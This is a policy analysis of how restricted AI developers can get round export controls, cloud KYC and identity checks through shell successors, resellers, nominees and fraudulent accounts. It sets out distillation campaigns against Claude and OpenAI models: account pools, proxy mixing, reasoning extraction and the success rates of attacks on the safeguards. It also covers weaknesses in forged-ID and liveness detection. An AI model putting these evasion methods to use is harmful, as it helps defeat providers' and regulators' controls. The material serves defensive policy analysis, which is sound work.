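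Cadence's staff in China knew who the customer was. In May 2015, three months after the listing, the head of sales there told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Employees concealed the connection from the company's export compliance staff, who therefore screened a name that revealed little about the customer.

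Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. BIS's civil penalty was about $95 million before the agencies credited some payments against each other.

Cadence's salespeople knew who was behind the new name, and their knowledge could count as the company's. The case is therefore good evidence that regulators will punish concealment inside a supplier. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a data centre whose staff honestly believed that Osier was independent. Few successor cases will produce a written instruction, as this one did, to avoid using the customer's real name.

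### Proposals for checks by compute providers

Export law places most of these duties on companies that sell or hold goods. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose also requiring anyone who rents out computing power on a large scale to check their customers routinely, much as banks must identify their account holders (*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, 2023).

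Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would verify the identity of customers who rent more than a set amount of computing, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models. Egan and Heim argue that controls on rental can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing or cut it off at any time, whereas an exported chip is difficult to get back.

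BIS's unfinished proposal of January 2024 was more specific about the checks. American cloud providers would have collected each foreign customer's:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- internet addresses used to reach the service
- beneficial owners, meaning people who held at least 25 per cent of the customer or had substantial control over it.

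Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks. This would have helped because information about customers is most easily lost when sales go through a reseller, although the provider would still have depended on the reseller to run the checks properly.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that, as well as checking customers' identities, providers verify some of what customers say about their activities, using billing and technical data that can be collected without reading customers' files. Thousands of chips working together for weeks suggest that a customer is training a large model, which would contradict a claim to run a video service. But a successor company could truthfully say that it was training a model, and the technical data would not show that the model was for the sanctioned developer.

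The November 2026 rule achieves part of what these proposals intended by having chip sellers, rather than a regulator, require the checks. But it lacks one advantage of reporting to the government. If a developer split its demand among ten unrelated operators, a government office that received reports from all ten could add up the total, provided it recognised the developer behind each account. However, the office would also hold sensitive commercial information about many companies that nobody suspects, which is a reason to set the reporting threshold high.

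### Will suppliers refuse lawful customers?

The main objection to these duties is that suppliers will turn away lawful customers because investigating them is expensive and a mistake could be ruinous. Suppose a data centre expects to make $1 million from a tenant, but fears a $140 million penalty, similar to Cadence's, if the tenant turns out to be restricted. It should refuse the tenant if it thinks the chance that the tenant is restricted is above about 0.7 per cent. If it expects regulators to catch only one violation in ten, the threshold rises to about 7 per cent.

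Either figure is far below a "high probability", so the data centre would refuse many tenants whom the law allows it to serve. The example exaggerates the danger to an honest supplier, because Cadence was penalised for a conspiracy and not for an innocent error. But a cautious company may still refuse these tenants, because it can't be sure how much smaller its own penalty would be.

The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) describes how banks restricted or ended business with whole categories of customers, including money transfer companies and charities working abroad, instead of assessing each customer. The Treasury found that profit was the main consideration, and compliance costs reduce the profit on a small account.

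Small foreign companies would probably suffer most in cloud computing too, especially those with Chinese founders or investors and no connection to a restricted developer. Finding out who controls a tenant may take as long when it wants 20 chips as when it wants 2,000. A seller hoping for a $2 billion order can afford a thorough investigation, but also has a strong reason to accept a convenient answer. Liability could therefore lead suppliers to refuse too many small customers and too few large ones, even though the large ones matter most to a restriction on computing power.

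The objection is a good reason to specify the checks more clearly, but not to remove liability. BIS could publish the checks it expects for a rental of a given size and commit not to penalise a supplier that had carried them out honestly. Its 2004 proposal included a similar protection, called a safe harbour. Evaders would learn to prepare for the published checks, so the protection should not cover a supplier that had other evidence against the customer, as Cadence's sales staff did.

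Clearer checks would not help a customer that a supplier had already refused by mistake. A cloud company can generally turn down business without explaining why, and the next one the customer tries may use the same screening database and make the same mistake. A requirement to give reasons and correct errors would help, but a real successor would also learn from the reasons what to change before applying again.

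## Access to AI models through accounts and resellers

Closing a developer's API account usually hinders it much less than refusing it a large amount of cloud compute. Accounts cost little and take minutes to open, and losing one has little effect on a developer that has thousands. A cloud company's refusal can set a developer back by months, because few other data centres have a thousand advanced chips to spare.

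Requests to a model are also easier to divide than a training run. Ten thousand questions get equally good answers whether they come from one account or ten thousand. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that on 24 and 25 July 2026 OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts that fitted a single pattern of extraction. They came from 4,000 users, an average of four each, and nobody would investigate a customer for sending so few. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users.

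### Law and terms of service

US law bars few customers from using a model over the internet, apart from those under OFAC's blocking sanctions. The export control on model weights, which BIS rescinded in November 2026, would not have changed this, because API customers don't receive the weights.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed strict limits on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic, over concerns that China and other blacklisted countries could use them. Anthropic then switched off public access to both models worldwide (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). Fable was generally available again by September. A supplier that cannot tell who is behind each account may have few ways to obey such an order other than cutting off all users.

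Most other restrictions on access are contractual. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test to its terms that excludes any company controlled by owners in an unsupported country, wherever the company operates. This includes companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such countries.

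Unlike the suspended BIS rule, Anthropic's test does not require the owner to be on a list, and it makes no exception for American companies. Aivres, Inspur's American subsidiary, would fail it if Inspur holds more than half of the shares. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese company and an American one would pass the numerical part of the test, because neither owns more than half. Osier Data would also pass that part, because its founders own it personally. Anthropic could exclude Osier only if it found out that someone in an unsupported country controls the company.

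OpenAI and Google also leave mainland China off the lists of places where they offer their APIs. They and Anthropic restrict how customers may use the answers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that all three had judged distillation by Chinese developers to be a breach of their terms, because the aim was to train competing models. A rule about use helps against successors because it applies to Osier whoever owns it. But the supplier can act on a breach only after noticing it, by which time it has already provided some of the answers.

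Breaking a supplier's terms is not in itself a crime, but opening accounts with stolen payment cards is fraud. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to penalise developers caught distilling American models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

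Seven months later, the figures were much larger. The table gives the counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Daily averages, calculated from these counts, allow comparison between periods of very different lengths.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
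| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured. It said Alibaba had been using a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and that when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If so, the bans only briefly interrupted the campaign.

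The counts of what each developer took are imprecise. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, well under half the later average. Either Alibaba sped up, or Anthropic later attributed traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June. The 25,000 accounts are also hard to reconcile with a first pool of 5,000.

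The number of exchanges also does not show how much a developer gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse. A developer has to work out which answers help, and a small, well-chosen set may improve the model more than millions of routine ones.

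The accused developers have said little in response. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In September the US cyber defence agency issued an advisory accusing six developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of systematic distillation. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

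China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right about the technique. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as standard in the industry and distilling from closed APIs as a grey area. It notes that Elon Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones, though Nvidia used models that anyone may download. But the ministry's argument does not address the more serious part of Anthropic's accusation, that the developers gained access through false identities and stolen payment details.

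Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It competes with these developers, and it used the same letter to the senators to ask for stricter export controls on chips.

### Resellers

According to Anthropic, restricted developers generally reach Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to customers Anthropic does not serve. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. Such networks also spread their traffic across other companies' cloud platforms, so Anthropic cannot shut them down on its own.

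Some resellers may belong to restricted developers. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose its parent. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training.

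The choice of models is weak evidence for that, because a service for customers in China might reasonably sell only models they cannot easily get elsewhere. The hidden parent matters more. If MiniMax owns the shell, Anthropic's ownership test plainly excludes it, but a supplier that saw only the shell's details would have had no reason to apply the test.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek acted as undisclosed resellers by forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly displayed Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests and used a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

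A developer can obtain a model's answers without an account. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediary services. Unlike computing time, which can be used only once, the same transcript can be sold to any number of buyers, and closing accounts does not stop the sale of transcripts already on the market.

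### From accounts to a named developer

To attribute a campaign, a supplier must show that a group of accounts is linked and then that a particular developer is behind the group. Evidence that helps show one may be useless for showing the other.

In its February report, Anthropic grouped the DeepSeek accounts by their shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. These signals alone could not identify the developer, so Anthropic used request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. Anthropic says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff.

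Anthropic attributed the activity to MiniMax using metadata, technical details of the infrastructure, and MiniMax's published product plans, whose dates matched the activity. When Anthropic released a new model, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The quick switch shows that the customer was well organised, but does little to identify it as MiniMax, since any competitor would have wanted the newest model. Other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms corroborated some of Anthropic's attributions.

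Shared resellers weaken the evidence from payments and timing. If one proxy service pays for 5,000 accounts, the common payment method identifies the service but not its customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

The supplier therefore has to attribute individual requests rather than whole accounts. Suppose a reseller's accounts send ten million requests, six million from Marlstone and the rest from other customers. If the supplier attributes all ten million to Marlstone, it overstates Marlstone's use by two thirds. If it counts only requests with evidence individually linking them to Marlstone, it will probably understate Marlstone's use, because some of Marlstone's requests will lack such evidence.

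The content of a request can also mislead a supplier about who holds the account. Anthropic found requests containing data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry, which might have suggested that the agency had a Claude account. According to Anthropic, an IT operator had sent the data to DeepSeek, which passed it on to Claude. The person who wrote the request probably did not know that Claude was answering it.

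OpenAI has been more cautious about attributing the July campaign. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence and withheld further details for security reasons. In November OpenAI attributed some extraction attempts to DeepSeek and others to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

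Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. Those based on metadata pointing to named employees seem fairly strong if its account is accurate, but outsiders cannot check the evidence. Agreement between American companies adds some support, but less than if they worked independently, because they share indicators.

How certain a supplier must be about who is behind an account depends on what it plans to do. It can close a pool of accounts opened with stolen cards without knowing who used them, because the fraud is sufficient reason. It needs much better evidence to tell the Senate that Alibaba was behind a pool of accounts, or to refuse a new company because its engineers have been matched to an old developer's accounts. Such a match can be wrong, because an engineer's public profile may still list an employer she has left.

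### Making each account less useful

Closing accounts one at a time has become routine, with no apparent end. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole network of accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove them all together. It has also begun to reduce what a distiller can get from any account that remains, which works even if Anthropic never learns who the customer is.

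The defences focus on the model's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. This is more valuable for training than the answer alone because it shows another model how to reach the answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three parts to the system that Anthropic set out in October 2026:

- Controls on the movement of reasoning between accounts. For one recent model, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced.
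- Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise attempts at extraction and block them.
- Penalties for persistent abusers, including bans, caps on use and charges for blocked requests.

Some restrictions apply only to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Restricting new accounts suits the problem well, since a distiller that loses an old account normally has to replace it with a new one. The charges, which began on 24 September, also make repeated attempts more expensive.

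The February figures of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts work out to about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, if each exchange yielded a tenth as much useful data, a developer distilling the model would need 240,000 accounts to collect the same amount. If each yielded a hundredth as much, it would need 2.4 million. A reseller might manage 240,000, but it would have to find far more identities and means of payment, and the network would be much easier to notice.

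Measures against distillers cause some problems for honest customers. Some software developers have had to rewrite programs that altered earlier parts of a conversation, and Anthropic can charge a legitimate customer for a request it blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) of paid traffic. Distillers are large customers, so a supplier with less money or less concern about competition might prefer to keep them.

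### What the October figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Distillers would get ten times as much data with a 90 per cent cut as with a 99 per cent cut. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic put the false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies to individual requests, the system wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate ones.

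Distillers can still learn from a model's final answers when its provider shows only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the exact reasoning, while the other's included only what an ordinary user sees, including a summary of the reasoning. The copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies had the most computing power tested, and it fell behind when they had less. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to hinder distillation, but a developer can still gain a good deal from what remains visible.

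Anthropic also measured extraction only on its own platform, so the figures do not show whether distillers went elsewhere. It has evidence that at least one, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), did. Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters when Anthropic repeated its accusations in October.

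A supplier can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers found a method the classifiers miss, the total would omit their data and the reduction would look larger than it was. The figures come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company admits it does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

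OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* supports the same conclusion, but it uses laboratory tests of whether an attack works, while Anthropic estimated how much data real distillers obtained. It reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. Even a low success rate can matter if someone makes enough attempts. At Alibaba's reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 0.2 per cent would be about 6,000 successes a day, if each exchange counted as one attack.

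None of these figures measures how many restricted developers still have access. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The users were asking Claude for help with their work, which an extraction classifier is not designed to stop.

The same is true of much of what an AI developer wants from a rival's model. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models. Such requests look much like any software company's, and hiding Claude's reasoning does not make the finished code less useful. If Osier wanted Claude only for programming, the October defences would hardly affect it, and Anthropic would have to establish who Osier was. Anthropic can already require identity verification when it sees signs of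 resale or of use from an unsupported country, but a careful successor may show neither.

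## What identity checks establish

Suppose Anthropic asks Osier Data to verify its identity. Osier's office manager photographs her passport, takes a selfie and enters the company's registration number. Everything she submits is true, so she passes. Anthropic has good evidence that she is who she says she is and that Osier exists, but it still does not know whether Osier is working for Marlstone.

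An identity check may try to answer any of four questions:

- Is the document genuine?
- Is the person presenting it its rightful holder?
- May that person act for the company?
- For whom does the company act?

Most identity checks cover a document and the person who holds it, and some also cover that person's authority to act for the company. Finding out who the company itself acts for usually depends on the company telling the truth.

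### Checking a person

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on identity checks for federal agencies, which other organisations may adopt voluntarily. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, divide the process into three steps:

1. **Resolution.** The supplier collects a document and details such as a name and date of birth, enough to single out one person.
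2. **Validation.** It examines the document for signs of forgery and compares the details with a reliable source, such as the agency that issues driving licences.
3. **Verification.** It confirms that the applicant is the document's holder, often by comparing her face with the photograph.

A remote face comparison also needs liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph, mask or recording. Passive systems only analyse the picture, while active ones require the user to do something, such as turn their head.

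NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), each stricter than the last.

| Level | What the supplier does | What the level is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Checks the applicant's details against reliable sources and takes some steps to link them to her | Automated mass sign-ups and invented identities |
| IAL2 | Collects more evidence and checks more rigorously that she is its holder | Basic forgeries, stolen documents and targeted attacks |
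| IAL3 | Has a trained agent meet her in person and records a biometric, such as her face or fingerprints | Advanced forgery, theft and deception |

The guidelines allow face-matching software to wrongly match at most one in 10,000 impostors, but they allow an automated document checker to accept up to one forgery in ten.

They also apply only to human beings and don't address whether a person is entitled to the service she wants. Even at IAL3, an agent who met Osier's office manager would learn nothing about Osier's customers.

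### Checking a company

A supplier typically verifies a business by comparing its legal name, address and registration number with an official register. This shows that the company exists, but anyone can copy those details from a public register. The supplier therefore also needs evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the company, such as a letter from a director.

A supplier can get some further evidence from a micro-deposit check, in which it sends a few cents to a bank account and asks the customer to report the exact amount. A correct answer shows that the customer can access the account, which the bank presumably opened only after its own identity check. If the account is in the company's name, the answer also suggests that the applicant has some connection to the company. The check does not show where the company's money comes from.

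A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide. Financial regulators introduced the system after the 2008 crisis, partly to help show which companies belonged to the same group. An accredited issuer checks a company's details before assigning the code. The public record can also name the company's direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that include its results in their own accounts.

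This can reveal an ordinary subsidiary. But a company may report that it has no such parent because people own it, which would be true of Osier.

The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a digital version of the LEI that can tie a named person to a role in a company. Its digital signatures can be traced back to the foundation that oversees the LEI system, so a supplier can confirm the role without relying on a scanned letter. This is probably the best available evidence that someone is authorized to act for a company, but a front company's purchasing manager could hold an equally valid credential.

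| Method | Is the document genuine? | Is she its holder? | May she act for the company? | For whom does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document inspection | Usually | No | No | No |
| Face matching with liveness detection | No | Usually | No | No |
| Business verification | Can confirm company papers | No | Only with proof of authority | No |
| Micro-deposit | No | Some evidence | Some evidence, if the account is the company's | No |
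| LEI record | No | No | No | Only if it reports a parent |
| vLEI role credential | Yes, for the credential itself | Yes, if she alone controls it | Yes, for the stated role | No |

### What AI and cloud companies ask for

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 as a condition of access to its advanced models. At first, each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). By October 2026, each person could verify only one account or organisation.

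OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells businesses to have their legal name, address and official documents ready, along with information about their activities or intended use of the service. OpenAI may also ask for a registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to complete the check. It may compare the answers with official records and screen the business for compliance risks. A customer that fails keeps its existing access, so the check protects particular models and features rather than the whole account.

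Anthropic introduced identity checks in 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number. The individual completing the check needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The listed requirements do not include information about the organisation's owners or proof that the individual is authorised to act for it.

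These checks on individuals resemble remote proofing at IAL2, though neither company's page claims to meet a NIST level.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, checks identity more thoroughly where the law requires it. AWS's *Manage accounts in India* explains that Indian rules oblige it to validate a customer's identity before giving access to anyone with an Indian contact or billing address. AWS also verifies the owners and legal representatives of some businesses that sell through its online marketplace, and could presumably do the same for customers who rent large numbers of chips.

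Google requires an organisation to submit a document showing the same name as its payments profile, and the person submitting it must have administrator access to that profile. This access shows that the person controls the profile, but not that the company has authorised them. An answer on Google's developer forum, *Google Cloud Billing Verification (Company Account)*, advises an Indian customer that an authorised representative can use their own ID instead of the owner's or a director's. This is convenient for large companies, but it means that Google may never see an ID belonging to anyone who controls the customer.

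### How often the checks fail

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested the parts of a remote identity check separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. The department set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

| Part of the check | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a document | 16 | 10 met every threshold, and 5 of those met every goal |
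| Detecting forged documents | 7 | 1 met every threshold |
| Active liveness detection | 6 | 3 met at least the threshold for stopping attacks |
| Passive liveness detection | 12 | 1 met the threshold for stopping attacks |

Document inspection was the weakest part of the Department of Homeland Security's RIVR tests. The department used IDs from Maryland and California, along with forgeries supplied through its investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one system rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 per cent of the forgeries. The best system, Microblink's, did far better. The company's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports that it accepted 0.88 per cent of forgeries and rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine documents.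 A supplier's ability to detect forged IDs therefore depends heavily on which vendor it chooses.

The selfie test used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's holder. That test is more realistic because an impostor is unlikely to choose a document at random. Even with similar impostors, one of the better vendors reported only 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts.

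Results for liveness detection varied widely. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

A newer threat is software that swaps one face for another during a live video call. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded six volunteers in 108 sessions, 72 of which used a face swap. Their system asked users to make random gestures and looked for flaws in the picture. It accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8 per cent) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1 per cent). Those numbers are too small to give reliable rates, and the researchers excluded sessions that timed out.

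The gestures improved detection. When users held still, the detector had a 0.878 probability of scoring a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. The probability rose to 0.988 when the detector averaged its scores over several gestures.

Human reviewers are not a dependable substitute. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell real images from AI-generated ones. They were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) cites a mean accuracy of 85 per cent in an earlier experiment with portraits. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, which may explain much of the difference. The 2026 study found that the best AI models now outperform young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits,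 so software may be more reliable than human reviewers.

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that image generators copied the general look of a document but not the physical features that experts examine, such as printing textures and security inks. Yet *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents.

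A remote identity checker sees only a picture of the document, and a forgery can pass without being good enough to fool a forensic expert. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested leading detection algorithms on photographs of printed, invented ID cards. When set to raise false alarms on about 10 per cent of untouched cards, the algorithms missed close to half of the altered ones.

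### The verified nominee

Better detection would make no difference to Osier's office manager, because her passport and face are real. A supplier might nevertheless reason as follows:

1. We have verified the person behind every account.
2. None of those people, and none of the companies they named, is restricted.
3. Therefore no restricted developer is using our service.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false, because the conclusion also depends on every account holder using the service only for herself or the company she named. A nominee holds an account for someone else. She may be an employee, a relative or a stranger who wants the money. An honest account holder can become a nominee later by handing over her password.

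Suppose a supplier receives 1,000 applications, 900 from honest customers and 100 from restricted developers. Half of the developers' applications use forged papers, and the other half come through nominees with real ones. The identity check accepts 90 per cent of applications with real papers and 2 per cent of those with forged papers.

The supplier will admit 810 honest customers, 45 nominees and one forger. Restricted developers are behind 10 per cent of the applications but only 5.4 per cent of the accounts, so the check nearly halves their share. If they respond by using nominees every time, the supplier will admit 90 nominees and the same 810 honest customers. Restricted developers' share will then return to 10 per cent, and the check will still turn away 90 honest customers.

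The supplier could ask each applicant who they are acting for. Some would answer truthfully, and a nominee who lied would at least have put a false statement on record.

### What verification still achieves

Finding nominees takes more effort than creating email addresses. If each person could hold only one account, the developers that Anthropic accused in February 2026 would have needed about 24,000 people, one for each fraudulent account. Assuming each person was paid $100, a large developer could afford the $2.4 million total, but recruiting that many people without any of them talking would be much harder.

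The extra cost matters less if one account provides a lot of access. A single verified reseller can serve many hidden customers, and a single company can rent hundreds of chips. Verification therefore hinders distillation through thousands of accounts more than it hinders renting computing power, for which Osier might need only one cooperative office manager.

Verification also gives the authorities someone to question. A nominee who knowingly lied to a supplier may face a fraud charge, which should deter some people from lending their names. The threat is weaker for people living in countries that will not cooperate, and it would be unfair to treat a nominee as guilty if the developer had deceived her too.

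Finally, the supplier gains records that may help it recognise a returning applicant. Temoshok and colleagues allow a supplier to search a new applicant's face against those of existing users, with at most one false match per 1,000 searches. At that rate, 100,000 honest applicants could produce 100 false matches, so the guidelines require a human review before the supplier refuses anyone. The search would not find a developer that used a different nominee each time.

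Identity checks would be harder to run across several suppliers than within one. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. It shares the data only with its fraud prevention partners or where the law requires. This is a reasonable promise to customers, but it probably means that a nominee whom Anthropic has banned could still pass another supplier's check.

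### Privacy and honest customers

Those limits exist because the data are sensitive. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared Anthropic would store their documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic says that its contractor Persona holds the IDs and selfies, and that it does not train its models on them. Keeping the images out of Anthropic's systems reduces one risk, but Persona serves other large companies, so a breach there could affect many people who have never heard of Persona.

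Honest customers also fail these checks. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the US government, tested five commercial services on 3,991 people using their own phones. The share of people wrongly rejected ranged from 10.5 to 53.1 per cent, depending on the service. One service rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Even at the lowest rate, a supplier with a million honest applicants would reject 105,000 of them on the first attempt, though many would presumably succeed on a second.

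Foreign owners of small companies may have particular trouble passing identity checks. In *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected*, a post on AWS's forum, a customer living outside the United States says AWS repeatedly rejected an American company's registration papers, tax letter and bank statement without saying what was wrong. One complaint does not show how common the problem is. But a foreign owner with a local company and bank account looks much like a front on paper, so a supplier that becomes stricter about fronts will probably reject more such customers.

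A good appeals process would limit the harm. NIST's guidelines require a way to resolve errors and recommend letting applicants who fail an automated fraud check take their case to a trained person. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override its verification results and that it cannot give further details about a decision, though some customers may be able to retry or appeal. Anthropic lets customers who have used up their attempts ask its staff to look at their case.

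Providers can afford to manually review a company that wants to rent 700 chips, and such a customer can reasonably expect questions about its owners and clients. Reviewing every API account this way would cost far too much. For API accounts, providers could require identification only for the models most worth copying, or after signs of bulk use. This would spare most honest customers while still making large networks of accounts more expensive.

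## What company registers reveal about owners

A supplier that asks Osier Data who owns it can check the answer against a company register, a government's official record of the companies formed under its laws. How much this helps depends mainly on the country. Some registers do not record owners, and others keep their names confidential.

### Shareholders and beneficial owners

A register typically shows a company's name, number, address and directors, and often its shareholders. The company supplies these details itself or through a formation agent, a business that sets up companies for clients. Traditionally the registrar checked only that the forms were complete.

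A shareholder can be another company or a nominee. To identify the people behind such shareholders, many governments also require companies to report their beneficial owners to a register. Companies must usually report anyone who holds about a quarter or more of the shares or votes, and usually anyone who controls the company in some other way.

Nominees are legal in most countries. A nominee shareholder typically signs a private agreement to pass on the dividends and vote as instructed. Companies can also have ordinary reasons for hiring a nominee director. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have a director who lives there, so foreign founders often pay a local person to fill the post. But a company that uses a nominee must still report its beneficial owner, and it files falsely if it reports the nominee instead.

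A beneficial ownership register can be less useful than a list of shareholders. If Marlstone openly sets up a foreign subsidiary, the list of shareholders shows Marlstone, which is the name the supplier needs. The beneficial ownership register may show nobody, because Marlstone might have dozens of investors, none with a quarter of the shares. It may also show nobody for a state-owned company such as Maginfra, because no person owns it. Governments designed these registers to identify the people behind money laundering, but most export restrictions on AI developers apply to companies.

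### What outsiders can see in each country

The table gives the main rules in the places that matter most here.

| Place | Ownership details open to the public | Stake at which a beneficial owner must be reported | Who can see beneficial owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on the state, often none | 25%, for foreign companies only | Government agencies, and banks with the customer's consent |
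| United Kingdom | Shareholders and beneficial owners | More than 25% | Everyone |
| European Union | Depends on the country | More than 25% (25% or more from July 2027) | Authorities, banks and people with a "legitimate interest" |
| Singapore | Shareholders, and whether they are declared nominees | More than 25% | Government agencies |
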